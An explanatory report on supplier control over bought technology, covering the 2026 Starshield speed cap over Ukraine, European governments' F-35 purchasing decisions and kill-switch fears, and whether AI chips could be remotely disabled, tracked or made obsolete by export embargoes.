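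Musk had already restricted Ukraine's service in 2022, when he ordered a Starlink blackout in areas including Kherson and Donetsk. He said he was worried about Russian escalation. A congressional aide told the Associated Press that Starshield, the military service, was created partly because of concern over Musk's control of Starlink. The US government was supposed to control Starshield, but in October 2026 it could not give a consistent account of who had slowed the service.

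### Did Ukraine stop striking refineries?

The cap came during a dispute about oil. Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries and blamed the attacks for high energy prices, which were hurting his party before the midterm elections on 3 November. Experts told Reuters that the main cause of the high prices was the American and Israeli war with Iran, which had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz.

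On 9 October, Witkoff and Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner met Ukrainian officials in Miami and complained that the strikes had continued despite repeated American requests to stop them. They also defended a deal under which Russia would supply more than 2.25 million barrels of diesel to the United States and other markets. Zelenskyy called the deal weak, and Trump called for elections in Ukraine. Reuters reported that American officials had privately threatened to stop warning Kyiv of Russian missile launches. The terminals began to fail five days after the meeting.

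The timing suggests a link with the strikes on refineries, but the officials who told Reuters about the White House order did not say the strikes were the reason for it. The cap was also a poor way to prevent them, because SpaceX does not offer its service over Russia, so a drone heading for a refinery deep inside the country would presumably have to navigate by other means. If someone in Washington did impose the cap because of the strikes, the aim was probably to hurt Ukraine elsewhere until it stopped them.

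Ukraine does not appear to have stopped attacking Russian oil facilities. i24NEWS's *White House behind Starshield speed limit over Ukraine* (2026) linked to a story headlined "Ukraine vows to resume strikes on Russian refineries". The word "resume" implies that Ukraine had paused its strikes, perhaps because Trump had just announced a truce on energy targets. On 12 November UNN's *Ukraine again records Starshield speed restrictions* listed a report that Ukraine's general staff had shown footage of an attack on Ust-Luga, a Baltic port through which Russia exports oil. Such an attack suggests that Ukraine was not yielding to Trump's worries about energy prices.

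By 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry had recorded the service working at more than 400 km/h. Kyiv had announced no concession in the meantime, so on the public evidence Washington or SpaceX removed the cap without getting anything in return. Kyiv may have made a private promise or attacked fewer refineries than it had planned. Ruling that out would require a count of strikes before and after the cap.

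The 2025 pause was a better means of pressure than the 2026 cap. In 2025 Washington publicly admitted what it was doing, and Zelenskyy knew how to end the pause. In 2026 the administration denied giving any order, so it could not openly offer to lift the cap in return for a change in Ukrainian policy, though it could have done so privately. The 2026 demand was also harder for Ukraine to meet. The 2025 ceasefire proposal bound Ukraine only if Russia accepted it, whereas stopping the refinery strikes would have meant giving up one of Ukraine's main ways of hurting Russia's war economy.

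### The response in Congress

The nine senators, four Republicans and five Democrats, wrote to the Pentagon's inspector general on 15 October. In their letter, reproduced in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators* (2026), they said that Ukraine's arrangement before the cap had included unlimited speeds, and asked whether any US official had approved the change or known of it in advance.

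The senators also worried about Americans in Ukraine. They wrote that diplomatic and military staff had been unable to reach their bunkers during Russian air raids, amid reported disruptions to intelligence sharing and early warning. They treated this as a separate problem with an unclear cause and did not attribute it to the speed cap.

On 27 October the inspector general declined to investigate and told the senators that the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, could better answer their concerns. The Air Force had already refused to answer journalists' questions. A spokeswoman for the inspector general said the office might reconsider if new information emerged. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, called the decision concerning and said an independent review was still necessary.

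Four senators asked for SpaceX's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Seek SpaceX Records on Reported Ukraine Satellite Limits* (2026). House members from Silicon Valley wrote to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They argued that either a contractor had made a life-and-death security decision alone or the president had restricted the communications of a country the United States supports. In either case, they wrote, foreign customers would conclude that American technology was unreliable. They promised that the next Congress would examine federal funding for Musk's companies, including more than $700 million for rural broadband.

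SpaceX risks losing public money over the episode, regardless of who gave the order. But members of Congress had mostly responded with questions, and they had more by mid-November. Ukraine's defence ministry began exploring its own satellite communications with two Finnish companies, Iceye and Nokia.

### The cap's return

On 12 November Zelenskyy said the 161 km/h limit was back, nearly three weeks after Ukraine had recovered full speed (Zoria, 2026, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*). Ukrainian forces had been recording the limit for several days. On 13 November senators were again demanding to know who had ordered it (Bellini, 2026, *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*).

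The new limit covered less territory. Zelenskyy first said it applied along the front line and over occupied land. H.ua reported that tests by the defence ministry and the armed forces found that it applied over occupied territory but not over Ukrainian-controlled land. The difference may be slight in practice, since an interceptor launched near the front can cross into occupied airspace within minutes.

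Interceptors could now chase jet-powered drones at full speed only once the drones were over Ukrainian-held land, which left Ukraine less time to stop them before they reached a city or power station. Zelenskyy warned that this was weakening the defence of energy infrastructure as winter approached, according to ABC News' *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine's energy defenses* (2026).

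The Starshield speed limit still affected strike drones, because they often operate over occupied territory. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) cites two Ukrainian military sources who said that some missions had suffered extremely heavy losses of drones and that commanders had cancelled others. The limit particularly affected medium-range types such as the FP-2, which can carry up to 200 kg of explosives and fly up to 700 km. Ukraine uses these drones against air defences, depots and launch sites behind the front.

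Zelenskyy told reporters on 13 November that SpaceX had denied any restrictions were in place and blamed a technical issue. He did not believe it, and it would be strange for a technical fault to follow the edge of occupied territory. SpaceX could have had a more innocent reason for a deliberate limit, such as keeping Russian drones off its network, as it had in February. However, the list of approved terminals should already do that, and SpaceX does not appear to have offered this explanation.

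The return of the cap also complicates the refinery theory. The midterm elections were over, so Trump had less reason to worry about fuel prices. Someone in Washington may have wanted Ukraine to hold back because American envoys were about to take a ceasefire proposal to the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, but no source has reported such a link.

In a BBC interview published in late November, Zelenskyy said Washington had sent "some positive signals". According to ForUA's *Зеленський пояснив, як обмеження Starlink заважають збивати реактивні «Шахеди»* (2026), he said Starlink service was back to normal over Ukrainian-held territory but still limited over occupied land.

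The limits were still in place in early December. Миронов (2026), in *Зеленский заявил об ограничениях доступа Украины к системе Starshield*, quotes Zelenskyy telling the American channel Newsmax that Ukraine was weak with the current restrictions on Starshield and without enough missile interceptors. The article comes from Vesti, a Russian state outlet with an interest in portraying Ukraine as weak, but the quotation is consistent with what Zelenskyy told the BBC. Washington has not publicly said what, if anything, it wants from Ukraine in return for lifting the limits.

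## Have buyers paid to become less dependent?

No government has publicly cancelled a signed F-35 order for fear of an American cut-off. The fear has had more effect on purchases not yet agreed, and it has prompted smaller steps such as looking for a second air-defence system from another supplier. Some F-35 users have also paid for software that limits the data the jet's logistics network sends to the United States.

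Buyers' fear of being cut off is hard to separate from their other motives. Since 2025 Washington has also imposed tariffs on its allies, asked some of them to pay more for their jets and delayed other weapons they had ordered. A government that mainly wants factory jobs can talk about sovereignty, while one that fears a cut-off may talk about price to avoid offending Washington.

### Canada's review

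In January 2023 Canada agreed to buy 88 F-35As to replace its CF-18s, which date from the 1980s. The government put the cost at C$19 billion. By June 2025 the auditor general had put it at C$27.7 billion, plus at least C$5.5 billion for bases, weapons and other needs.

Mark Carney ordered a review of the purchase in March 2025, soon after he became prime minister. President Trump had started a trade war with Canada and was saying it should become the 51st state. Carney's government also wanted more work for Canadian factories. Security, tariffs, cost and jobs therefore all played some part from the start, and ministers have not said how much each counts.

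Canada has committed money for at least 16 F-35 jets and ordered spare parts, according to *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase* (The Canadian Press, 2026). CBC reported in February 2026 that the government was also paying for components for 14 more. Canada's air force received its first two F-35s in October, at a US base in Arizona.

On 29 October the defence minister, David McGuinty, said that the full order was still under review and that the government would take all the time it needed. He mentioned industrial benefits and the drones that may one day fly alongside fighters. The review has no deadline (Buckby 2026, *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets*), and the government had still not decided by 12 November, when Teige (2026) published *Canada Weighs Gripen*.

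The main alternative is Saab's Gripen E, a Swedish fighter that lost to the F-35 in Canada's competition. Radio-Canada reported in 2025 that the F-35 scored 95 per cent for military capability in that contest and the Gripen 33 per cent. Saab is now also competing on industrial benefits. It wants to open a Gripen assembly line in Canada if Ottawa orders at least 40 aircraft, and promises 6,000 to 10,000 jobs, according to *Sorry, F-35* (Buckby, 2026). Saab expects half of the work on the Gripen and its GlobalEye surveillance aircraft to go to Quebec, 26 per cent to Ontario and the rest to the western and Atlantic provinces.

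Saab has also agreed with CAE, a Montreal company that trains pilots, to carry out Gripen training in Canada. The two companies say that critical information about operations and mission systems would stay under Canadian control (Ritchie, 2026, *Saab says pilot training will take place in Canada*). In late October Saab named Canadian aerospace firms that would help it build the jets (Pugliese, 2026, *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab*).

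Canada may buy both F-35s and Gripens. *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens* (Charron, 2026) cites industry sources who said the government was considering a mixed fleet that could exceed 88 aircraft. That might please both Washington and Canadian manufacturers, but the air force would need separate spare parts, simulators and trained mechanics for each type.

American objections to a mixed fleet have softened. In January 2026 the US ambassador to Canada, Pete Hoekstra, warned that the two countries would have to change Norad, their joint air-defence command, if Canada did not buy all 88 F-35s. By June he said a mixed fleet would not jeopardise Norad (Ha, 2026, *Canada's possible mixed fighter jet fleet 'would not kill Norad'*).

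### What a Gripen would change

A Canadian Gripen would still need American help to fly, because GE Aerospace makes its F414 engine and American export law covers the engine and its parts. The Carter administration used such a veto in 1978, when it stopped Sweden from selling India the Viggen, an earlier Saab fighter, because its engine was based on an American design.

The Gripen would also use Link 16, the encrypted radio network through which NATO aircraft share the positions of friendly forces and targets. The United States controls much of the encryption. Canada would find it hard to do without Link 16 whichever fighter it flew, because its fighters defend North America alongside American ones.

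| Need | F-35 | Gripen E assembled in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | American | American, though Saab offers overhauls in Mississauga, near Toronto |
| Encrypted data links | Under US control | Under US control |
| Mission data | Programmed mostly in the United States | Canada could probably do more of the work itself |
| Other spare parts | From a shared pool that the US government manages | From Canadian, Swedish and American suppliers |
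| Permission to resell | United States | Sweden and the United States |

The Gripen would give Canada more time in a dispute with the United States. Mechanics in Mississauga could keep engines running until their American parts ran out, and Canada could buy spare engines in advance. Canadian programmers could update the jet's data on enemy radars without going through an American laboratory. These measures would help if supplies were gradually reduced or a dispute lasted some months.

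Gripens would help Canada much less if the United States became openly hostile, a possibility raised by Trump's remarks about a 51st state. The fleet would eventually run out of engine parts, and Canada would already have lost the American half of its air defence. Canada would also depend on Sweden, which would have reason to avoid a fight with Washington because its own air force flies the same American engines.

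The French Rafale has a French engine and comes closest among European fighters to being free of American control, but its buyers depend on France, which in 1967 refused to deliver 50 Mirage fighters that Israel had ordered. Four countries build the Eurofighter, and any of them can obstruct an export, as Germany did when it held up a sale to Turkey until 2025.

### Spain, Portugal and Switzerland

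Spain made the clearest choice against the F-35. In August 2025 its defence ministry said it would rely on the Eurofighter and, later, the Future Combat Air System, a fighter that Spain, France and Germany then hoped to have in service around 2040. The government planned to spend 85 per cent of its additional defence money in Europe. Spanish factories help build the Eurofighter, so industrial policy motivated the choice at least as much as fear of a cut-off.

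If Spain keeps to its decision, its navy will probably have no jets once its ageing Harriers retire. The Harriers fly from a short-decked ship, and the F-35B is the only Western fighter on sale that could replace them.

Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, stated the fear most directly when he questioned buying the F-35 in March 2025 because of the American position on NATO. Accounts differ on how close Portugal was to a purchase. *Portugal's arms industry is taking off* (Faget, 2026) describes a deal that was practically final, but *Portugal Drops Plans for F-35 Citing U.S. Political Uncertainty* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that the ministry had earlier said it had not begun any purchase. The ministry's account is more convincing, since Portugal had still not opened a formal process in September 2026. Melo therefore had no contract to cancel, and Portugal gave up little.

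He has since become less definite. In November 2025 he wanted American and European manufacturers to compete, according to Reuters' *Portugal wants US, European fighter jet makers to compete for future deal*. His air force prefers the American F-35, which it ranked ahead of the Gripen after comparing four fighters on 20 technical criteria, according to ECO News' *Portuguese Air Force favors Lockheed Martin F-35*. The purchase would cover 14 to 28 aircraft and cost €3 billion to €5 billion.

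Both sides campaigned harder in the autumn of 2026. João Gomes Cravinho, a former Portuguese defence minister, said that buying the F-35 would be a "grave error" because Portugal would depend on the United States for support, software and parts for decades (Valduga, 2026, *Ex-ministro da Defesa de Portugal diz que comprar o F-35 seria um*). Twelve days later Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said in Lisbon that Portugal should buy the jet, but left the decision to its government, according to Executive Digest's *Rubio defende que Portugal compre aviões norte-americanos F-35* (2026).

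On 22 October Melo said that the choice would take account of relations with Washington and would not be made that year, according to ECO's *Nuno Melo quer serviço militar voluntário em 2027* (2026). Those relations could be a reason to avoid American jets or to buy them. Bruno Oliveira Martins, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, told Faget that Portugal seems to have little autonomy from the United States in military matters. If he is right, Portugal's dependence makes a European fighter both attractive and risky to choose.

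Switzerland cut its order from 36 F-35A jets to about 30, mainly because of price. Swiss voters narrowly approved 6 billion francs for new fighters in 2020, and the government believed it had a fixed price, but the US government disagreed. In August 2025 the Swiss Federal Council conceded that it could not enforce a fixed price, and estimated the extra cost at 650 million to 1.3 billion francs. US inflation, raw material costs and US tariffs could all raise the price. A parliamentary committee later found that Switzerland had never had a fixed price, according to *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter* (Larson, 2026).

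In March 2026 the Swiss government asked parliament for an extra 394 million francs rather than the 1.1 billion needed to buy all 36 F-35s (*Swiss set to buy six fewer F-35 fighter jets*, Swissinfo). It would pay about 7 per cent more than planned for 17 per cent fewer jets. It refused to withdraw from the purchase on security grounds (*Swiss cutting F-35 order by six*, Breaking Defense, 2026). It had warned that without the F-35 it could not guarantee the safety of Swiss airspace from 2032, when its older fighters retire. In September the lower house of parliament also refused to halt the purchase (*Parliament approves CHF3.4 billion for Swiss Armed Forces*, Swissinfo, 2026).

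Switzerland did respond to dependence when buying Patriot air-defence systems. Washington had delayed the Swiss delivery by four to five years so that Ukraine could have the systems first. The Swiss government kept its order but said it was considering a second system, preferably European, to reduce dependence on "a single supply chain and a single country" (Bloomberg's *Swiss Reduce F-35 Order to 30, Mull European Air Defense System*, 2026). The delay was the immediate reason, but it had also shown the Swiss the risk of relying on one supplier.

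### Buyers that stayed

Denmark had more reason than any other European buyer to fear a cut-off, because Trump wanted Greenland. In March 2025 a former defence official told Defense One (2025) that if Washington kept challenging Danish and Canadian territory, it was "very hard to see how they remain with the [F-35] program". Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said publicly that he regretted helping to choose the F-35. He could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Denmark's weapons.

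Seven months later Denmark announced that it would buy 16 more F-35s, for a total of 43, saying it needed a larger fleet to meet its NATO commitments. It already flew the jet, so a different fighter would have meant new training, new parts and a long wait. Denmark had less to lose by choosing a new supplier for ground-based air defence, and in September 2025 it picked the French-Italian SAMP/T over the American Patriot. The government cited price and delivery time, but the choice also avoided adding another American system.

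The Netherlands decided in 2024 to buy six more F-35s, which will bring its fleet to 58. Lockheed Martin's *The F-35 Advantage* quotes Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister during the kill-switch debate, as saying that it was in everyone's interest to keep the programme running. Germany ordered 35 F-35s after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, mainly for its nuclear role, and has kept that order. In October 2025 *Der Spiegel* reported that the German defence ministry wanted 15 more.

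| Government | What it did | Main stated reason | Position and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Put 88 jets under review | Whether the deal was the best one for Canada | At least 16 committed, no decision (November 2026) |
| Spain | Shelved its F-35 plans | Spending defence money in Europe | Eurofighter preferred (August 2025) |
| Portugal | Questioned a future purchase | American unpredictability towards NATO | No order and no decision in 2026 (October 2026) |
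| Switzerland | Cut 36 jets to about 30 | Price | First jets due in 2028 (October 2026) |
| Denmark | Added 16 jets | NATO commitments | 43 planned (October 2025) |
| Netherlands | Added six jets | A stronger air force | 58 planned (2024) |
| Germany | Kept its order for 35 | Nuclear role | 15 more under discussion (October 2025) |

The stated reasons suggest that fear affected what governments said more than what they ordered. Portugal spoke most openly about American reliability, but had no order to cancel. Denmark faced the most direct threat and bought more American jets. However, the table cannot show decisions that were never publicly debated, such as a government quietly excluding American jets from its next competition.

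### The dispute over flight data

An earlier group of buyers won a concession without changing aircraft. According to Pentagon documents that Defense News obtained in 2019, at least two foreign partners had threatened to leave the F-35 programme or stop sending data to the United States. They worried that ALIS, the jet's original logistics system, could show the US military and Lockheed Martin when and where their aircraft flew.

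Concerns about the system's data security were several years old by then. An Australian review had raised them in 2013, but the Pentagon did not recognise the problem as a serious deficiency until December 2016. One of the documents described the American armed services as "ambivalent" about it. A Norwegian defence ministry consultant said publicly that user countries needed a filter to keep sensitive data from Lockheed Martin, according to Israel Defense's *Norway*.

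In August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $26 million contract to build a data filter for the F-35. The foreign partners paid for it, as TWZ's *Foreign F-35 users spend millions* reported. The filter let a country review outgoing data and block what it did not want to share. By June 2019 Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy had it. A later version was meant to let a country block only the sensitive parts of a message instead of the whole message.

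A buyer that blocks data to hide most of its flying from the supplier has to accept worse support, because the programme office and Lockheed Martin use that data to predict when parts will fail. Without it, an air force may have to carry out extra inspections, and Lockheed Martin may struggle to supply the right parts in time, which would keep more jets on the ground.

The documents do not name the countries that threatened to leave. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who ran the programme, said nobody had ever made such a threat to him. The partners may have made the threat to someone else, or an official may have exaggerated it. If they did make it, the filter probably removed their main reason to go. The filter cost $26 million, about a third of the price of one F-35 and far less than a new fleet.

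This is the clearest case of buyers paying for more control, but they only reduced American monitoring and remained just as dependent in other ways. TWZ pointed out at the time that the filter would not help if the connection failed altogether in a crisis.

### Why leaving is so hard

Past spending is a poor reason to keep an unsuitable aircraft, but a country that has trained F-35 pilots and built secure hangars can add another F-35 for less than it would cost to introduce a different type. Canada is moving into this position while it reviews its order, because each F-35 it accepts raises the cost of stopping at 16.

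No European company sells a stealth fighter, so an air force that considers stealth essential would have to accept a less capable jet in every war to protect itself against a cut-off that may never come. The F-35 came first in both the Canadian and Portuguese assessments, but the Gripen scored poorly in Canada and came second in Portugal, which suggests that military planners disagree about how much less capable it is.

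Replacement also takes years. Swiss voters approved new fighters in 2020, and the first should arrive in 2028. If Switzerland had withdrawn from the purchase in 2026, and a new competition and delivery had taken another eight years, the first replacement would have arrived in 2034, two years after the old fighters were due to retire. Canada's CF-18s are ageing too, so a long review reduces the number of alternatives that could arrive in time.

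Alliances also make it harder for buyers to become less dependent. Germany cannot use a Gripen for its mission of carrying American nuclear bombs, and Canada must work closely with the US Air Force every day. For small countries, buying American equipment can help keep Washington's goodwill. Hirschman's influence effect can therefore operate without anyone cutting off supplies, because a buyer may choose American equipment partly to preserve a relationship it already depends on.

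A mixed fleet reduces dependence on one supplier but can be expensive. Canada's parliamentary budget officer estimated in 2023 that 88 F-35s would cost about C$74 billion over their lifetime. If a second type raised this by a tenth, to take an illustrative figure, Canada would pay over C$7 billion more and still depend on American engines and data links. Extra spare parts would cost much less. Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled on a large scale, but F-35 users rely on a shared pool that is already short of parts, so a buyer may find little to store.

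### Who benefits from the kill-switch story?

The kill-switch claim helps European manufacturers sell their own jets. Saab cannot match the F-35's stealth, so it has good reason to draw attention to who controls the aircraft. Its Gripen vice president, Daniel Boestad, told Faget that the jet would be "a truly European solution" for Portugal and would strengthen the country's "technological sovereignty", although the Gripen's engine is American.

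Lockheed Martin has the opposite interest. It calls the kill-switch claim "a false narrative" and says Britain has confirmed that its fleet operates independently. The denial is probably right, but "independently" overstates the autonomy of a fleet that relies on American-run support. A former minister such as Gomes Cravinho can argue against the F-35 because of that reliance without believing in a kill switch.

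Some warnings about dependence also go too far. Value the Markets' *Europe and Canada are eyeing alternatives to American-made fighter jets. Here's why* cites the view that delayed upgrades alone could make a whole fleet inoperable if relations soured. But a fleet could probably do without upgrades for longer than any other kind of support. The military risk is still real, whichever company gains from talking about it.

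Switzerland's case suggests that commercial interests did not create all of the concern about supplier dependence. Switzerland builds no fighters or long-range air-defence systems that compete with American ones, publicly denied that anyone could block its F-35s, and refused to leave the F-35 programme. After one long delay, it still concluded that it did not want all its air defence to come from a single country.

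## Could AI chips be disabled or starved of support in the same way?

An AI chip that runs in its owner's data centre is much harder to control after sale than an F-35 or an EUV machine. It works without a connection to the manufacturer, the owner's technicians can replace it, and there is no public evidence that a supplier can switch it off. A state that lost its supplier would keep most of its computing power for years, but it would fall behind quickly because the rest of the world is adding chips so fast.

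Suppliers could gain much more control over future chips by designing them to need a licence that expires. Researchers have worked out how this might be done, but no company appears to sell such an AI chip. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, does offer software that estimates a chip's location.

### Chips compared with fighters and lithography machines

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which come on a module with fast memory. A typical server holds eight of them.

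| | F-35 | EUV machine | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear | Engine, coating and electronics need constant work | Light source and mirrors need constant care | No moving parts; faults in up to about 9 per cent a year |
| Spare parts | From a pool that the US government manages | From ASML and a few other firms | Whole modules from the maker; fans, cables and power supplies from many firms |
| Supplier's engineers | Needed for much depot work | In the factory day and night | Seldom needed on site |
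| Software updates | New weapons, fixes and mission data | Fixes and improvements | Security fixes and support for new AI software |
| Connection to supplier | Needed after 30 days or more, officially | Continuous | Not needed |
| Useful life | Decades | Probably decades | About five or six years in cloud companies' accounts |
| Number in use | More than 1,100 | 314 | Millions |
| Moving and hiding | Needs an air base | About 180 tonnes, in pieces on several aircraft | An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kg |

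Some of the best public evidence on wear comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes training a large language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Over 54 days, faulty chips interrupted training 148 times and faults in their memory another 72 times. That is 1.3 faults per 100 chips, or about 9 per 100 a year. Some of the chips probably worked again after a restart, so the rate of permanent loss may be lower.

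Meta's software handled almost all the interruptions, and staff had to step in substantially only three times. The system did useful work more than 90 per cent of the time, whereas American F-35s were fit for at least one mission less than half the time in 2025, even with full support.

Stripping broken equipment for parts also works better in a data centre than in an F-35 squadron, because grounded jets tend to lack the same few parts. If one chip in an eight-chip server fails, technicians can use the other seven to repair other servers of the same type.

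An AI chip needs nothing like the F-35's mission data updates. It will do the same calculations in five years with the software it has today. An owner without updates would miss security fixes, and the newest AI programs might eventually not run on the old software. Skilled programmers could delay this problem for some time.

Newer equipment may depend more on its maker. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack that weighs about 1.4 tonnes. Some of its cooling parts and connectors come from few suppliers, and a leak could stop many chips at once. The Llama 3 figures come from an older design, so they are weak evidence of how well such a rack would run without support.

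Chips are also easy to move. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In March 2026, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

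A large group of AI chips is hard to hide because it needs conspicuous power lines and cooling equipment. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and the rest of the data centre may need another 700 watts per chip, so 100,000 H100s could draw about 140 megawatts. A state could conceal a few thousand chips much more easily.

### Which controls work on today's chips?

A supplier can already disable computing that a customer rents, and the customer has no chips to repair or hide. A cloud company can close an account within minutes, much as the US government's order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models.

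The US government has begun to use this control more. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules on remote access to advanced chips, to stop buyers getting round export limits by renting computers in third countries. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, writes that the rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

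On public evidence, suppliers cannot remotely disable or throttle AI chips that a buyer owns and runs itself. Nvidia could in principle write a software update that slowed its chips down, but the owner decides whether to install it. A buyer that feared such an update could keep the old version and disconnect the data centre from the internet.

A supplier could also cut off support for AI chips, though this would do far less damage than cutting off support for a fighter fleet. The chips' owner would get no replacements under warranty, no new software and no help with difficult faults. Its data centres would lose chips gradually, and it could choose which work to give up.

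Washington can also forbid buyers to resell AI chips, as it does with weapons, but this ban is hard to enforce because a van can carry several servers. Chips can also be monitored as weapons are, and Nvidia's customers already run software that makes this possible.

The supplier's strongest measure is to stop selling new chips. This is an ordinary embargo and does not affect chips already delivered, just as Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme did not affect its existing aircraft. An embargo matters more for chips than for aircraft because chips become outdated faster. An air force can fly the same fighter for 30 years, but an AI developer that used the same chips for even five would be at a serious disadvantage.

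### How far would a state fall behind?

Suppose a state holds a share *s* of the world's AI computing and loses all access to new chips. A fraction *f* of its chips fails each year, while the world's total multiplies by *g*. After *t* years its share is:

s × (1 − f)^t ÷ g^t

Suppose a state starts with 10 per cent of the world's AI chips, gets no new ones and loses 9 per cent of its chips a year, the rate in Meta's data. If the world's total doubles every year, the state's share after two years is 10 × 0.91² ÷ 2², or about 2.1 per cent.

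Recent growth has been faster than that. In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the state's share after two years would be about 0.8 per cent.

| Years after the cut-off | Chips still running | Share if the world's total doubles yearly | Share if it grows 3.3-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
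| 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 91% | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 83% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Almost all of this decline comes from growth elsewhere. Even if none of the state's chips failed, its share would fall to 0.9 per cent after two years at the faster rate. Withholding repairs would therefore add little to the effect of withholding new chips, whereas for an F-35 fleet repairs matter most.

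The calculation assumes that the state can neither make chips nor smuggle them in. If it instead obtained new chips each year equal to half of its original stock, it would have 78 per cent more computing after two years, but its share would still have fallen to 1.6 per cent. The growth rate may also change, because Epoch's estimate describes a boom that a shortage of electricity or money could end.

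A state can fall far behind and still train and run large models. Suppose its original 10 per cent consisted of a million H100s. About 830,000 would still work after two years. Meta needed about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, so the state could in principle repeat that training in less than two days. It could also keep running every model it already had.

The state might even be able to train better models than before. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though with wide uncertainty. At that pace, two years of better methods would let each chip do the training work that about eight did before. With 83 per cent of its chips left, the state could do the work of more than six times its original stock. This depends on its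 researchers discovering or copying the new methods.

How much a cut-off hurts a state therefore depends on what it wants to use its computing for. A government that wants to lead in AI would find a fall from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent disastrous. One that mainly wants to run a surveillance system or write malicious software might barely notice for several years. A state that already has an advanced model may need only enough chips to run it.

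### Proposals for control inside the chip

Current AI chips run well without support from their makers, so some researchers want to build controls into new ones. These controls, which they call hardware-enabled mechanisms, would report on a chip's use or restrict it.

Two reports from January 2024 set out much of the agenda. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued that advanced chips already had many of the necessary security features, but that these needed strengthening. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, examined whether the US government could allow more chip exports if the hardware limited how buyers used the chips.

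RAND's report focused on two designs. With "offline licensing", a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. With a "fixed set", a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a specific group of other chips, so nobody can combine many small purchases into one large training system.

Since then, companies have put the reporting functions into use much faster than the restrictive ones.

| Function | Status in December 2026 | What it can do to a chip |
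|---|---|---|
| Signed proof of a chip's identity and software | On sale in Nvidia's newer chips | Nothing; it only reports |
| Location estimate from signal delay | Private demonstrations in 2025; now part of Nvidia's monitoring service | Nothing; it only reports |
| Licence for sharing a chip between virtual machines | On sale as software | Slows those virtual machines |
| Time-limited licence enforced by the chip | Proposed | Slow or stop it |
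| Fixed set of connected chips | Proposed | Limit the size of the system it can join |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Proposed, with several outline designs | Enforce changeable rules on its use |

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
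2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.
4. From the delay, the server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Servers in other places repeat the test to narrow down the area.

Suppose a buyer has a licence to use a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and officials want to know whether it has gone to China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. Light takes about 13 milliseconds to travel there and back, and a signal in optical fibre takes about 20. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from the chip within five milliseconds of querying it, the chip must be less than 750 km away, so it can't be in Hainan.

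A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be in China or the network in Johor may be busy. An owner can add delay but cannot remove it, so interference can only make a chip appear further away than it is.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. In optical fibre, that distance changes the reply time by about a third of a millisecond. This is easily accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to tell apart two data centres in one city, and it may not show which side of a border a chip is on.

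The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone extracted it, a computer in Johor could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The method cannot locate a chip that its owner has switched off or disconnected. Officials can infer from a missing reply that something has changed, as ASML could from a lost connection, but somebody then has to visit the chip's last known address.

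With so many chips, officials would need to make many of those visits. If they monitored a million chips and 1 per cent stopped replying each month for innocent reasons, they would have 10,000 chips to investigate every month, although one visit could account for many of them. The State Department began only a little over 390 Blue Lantern checks in all of fiscal year 2025.

### Nvidia's location software

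In December 2025 Nvidia announced its tracking software, which it first presented as a convenience for customers. The optional service would let data centre operators monitor the health of all their GPUs. Nvidia told CNBC that the software could not disable a chip, saying "There is no kill switch," according to a report that Vietnam Star carried. The Decoder reported that China's cybersecurity agency had already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company denied.

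The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026. Customers install a small program on each server, and it sends data on temperature, power use, faults and workload to Nvidia. The program cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can check this.

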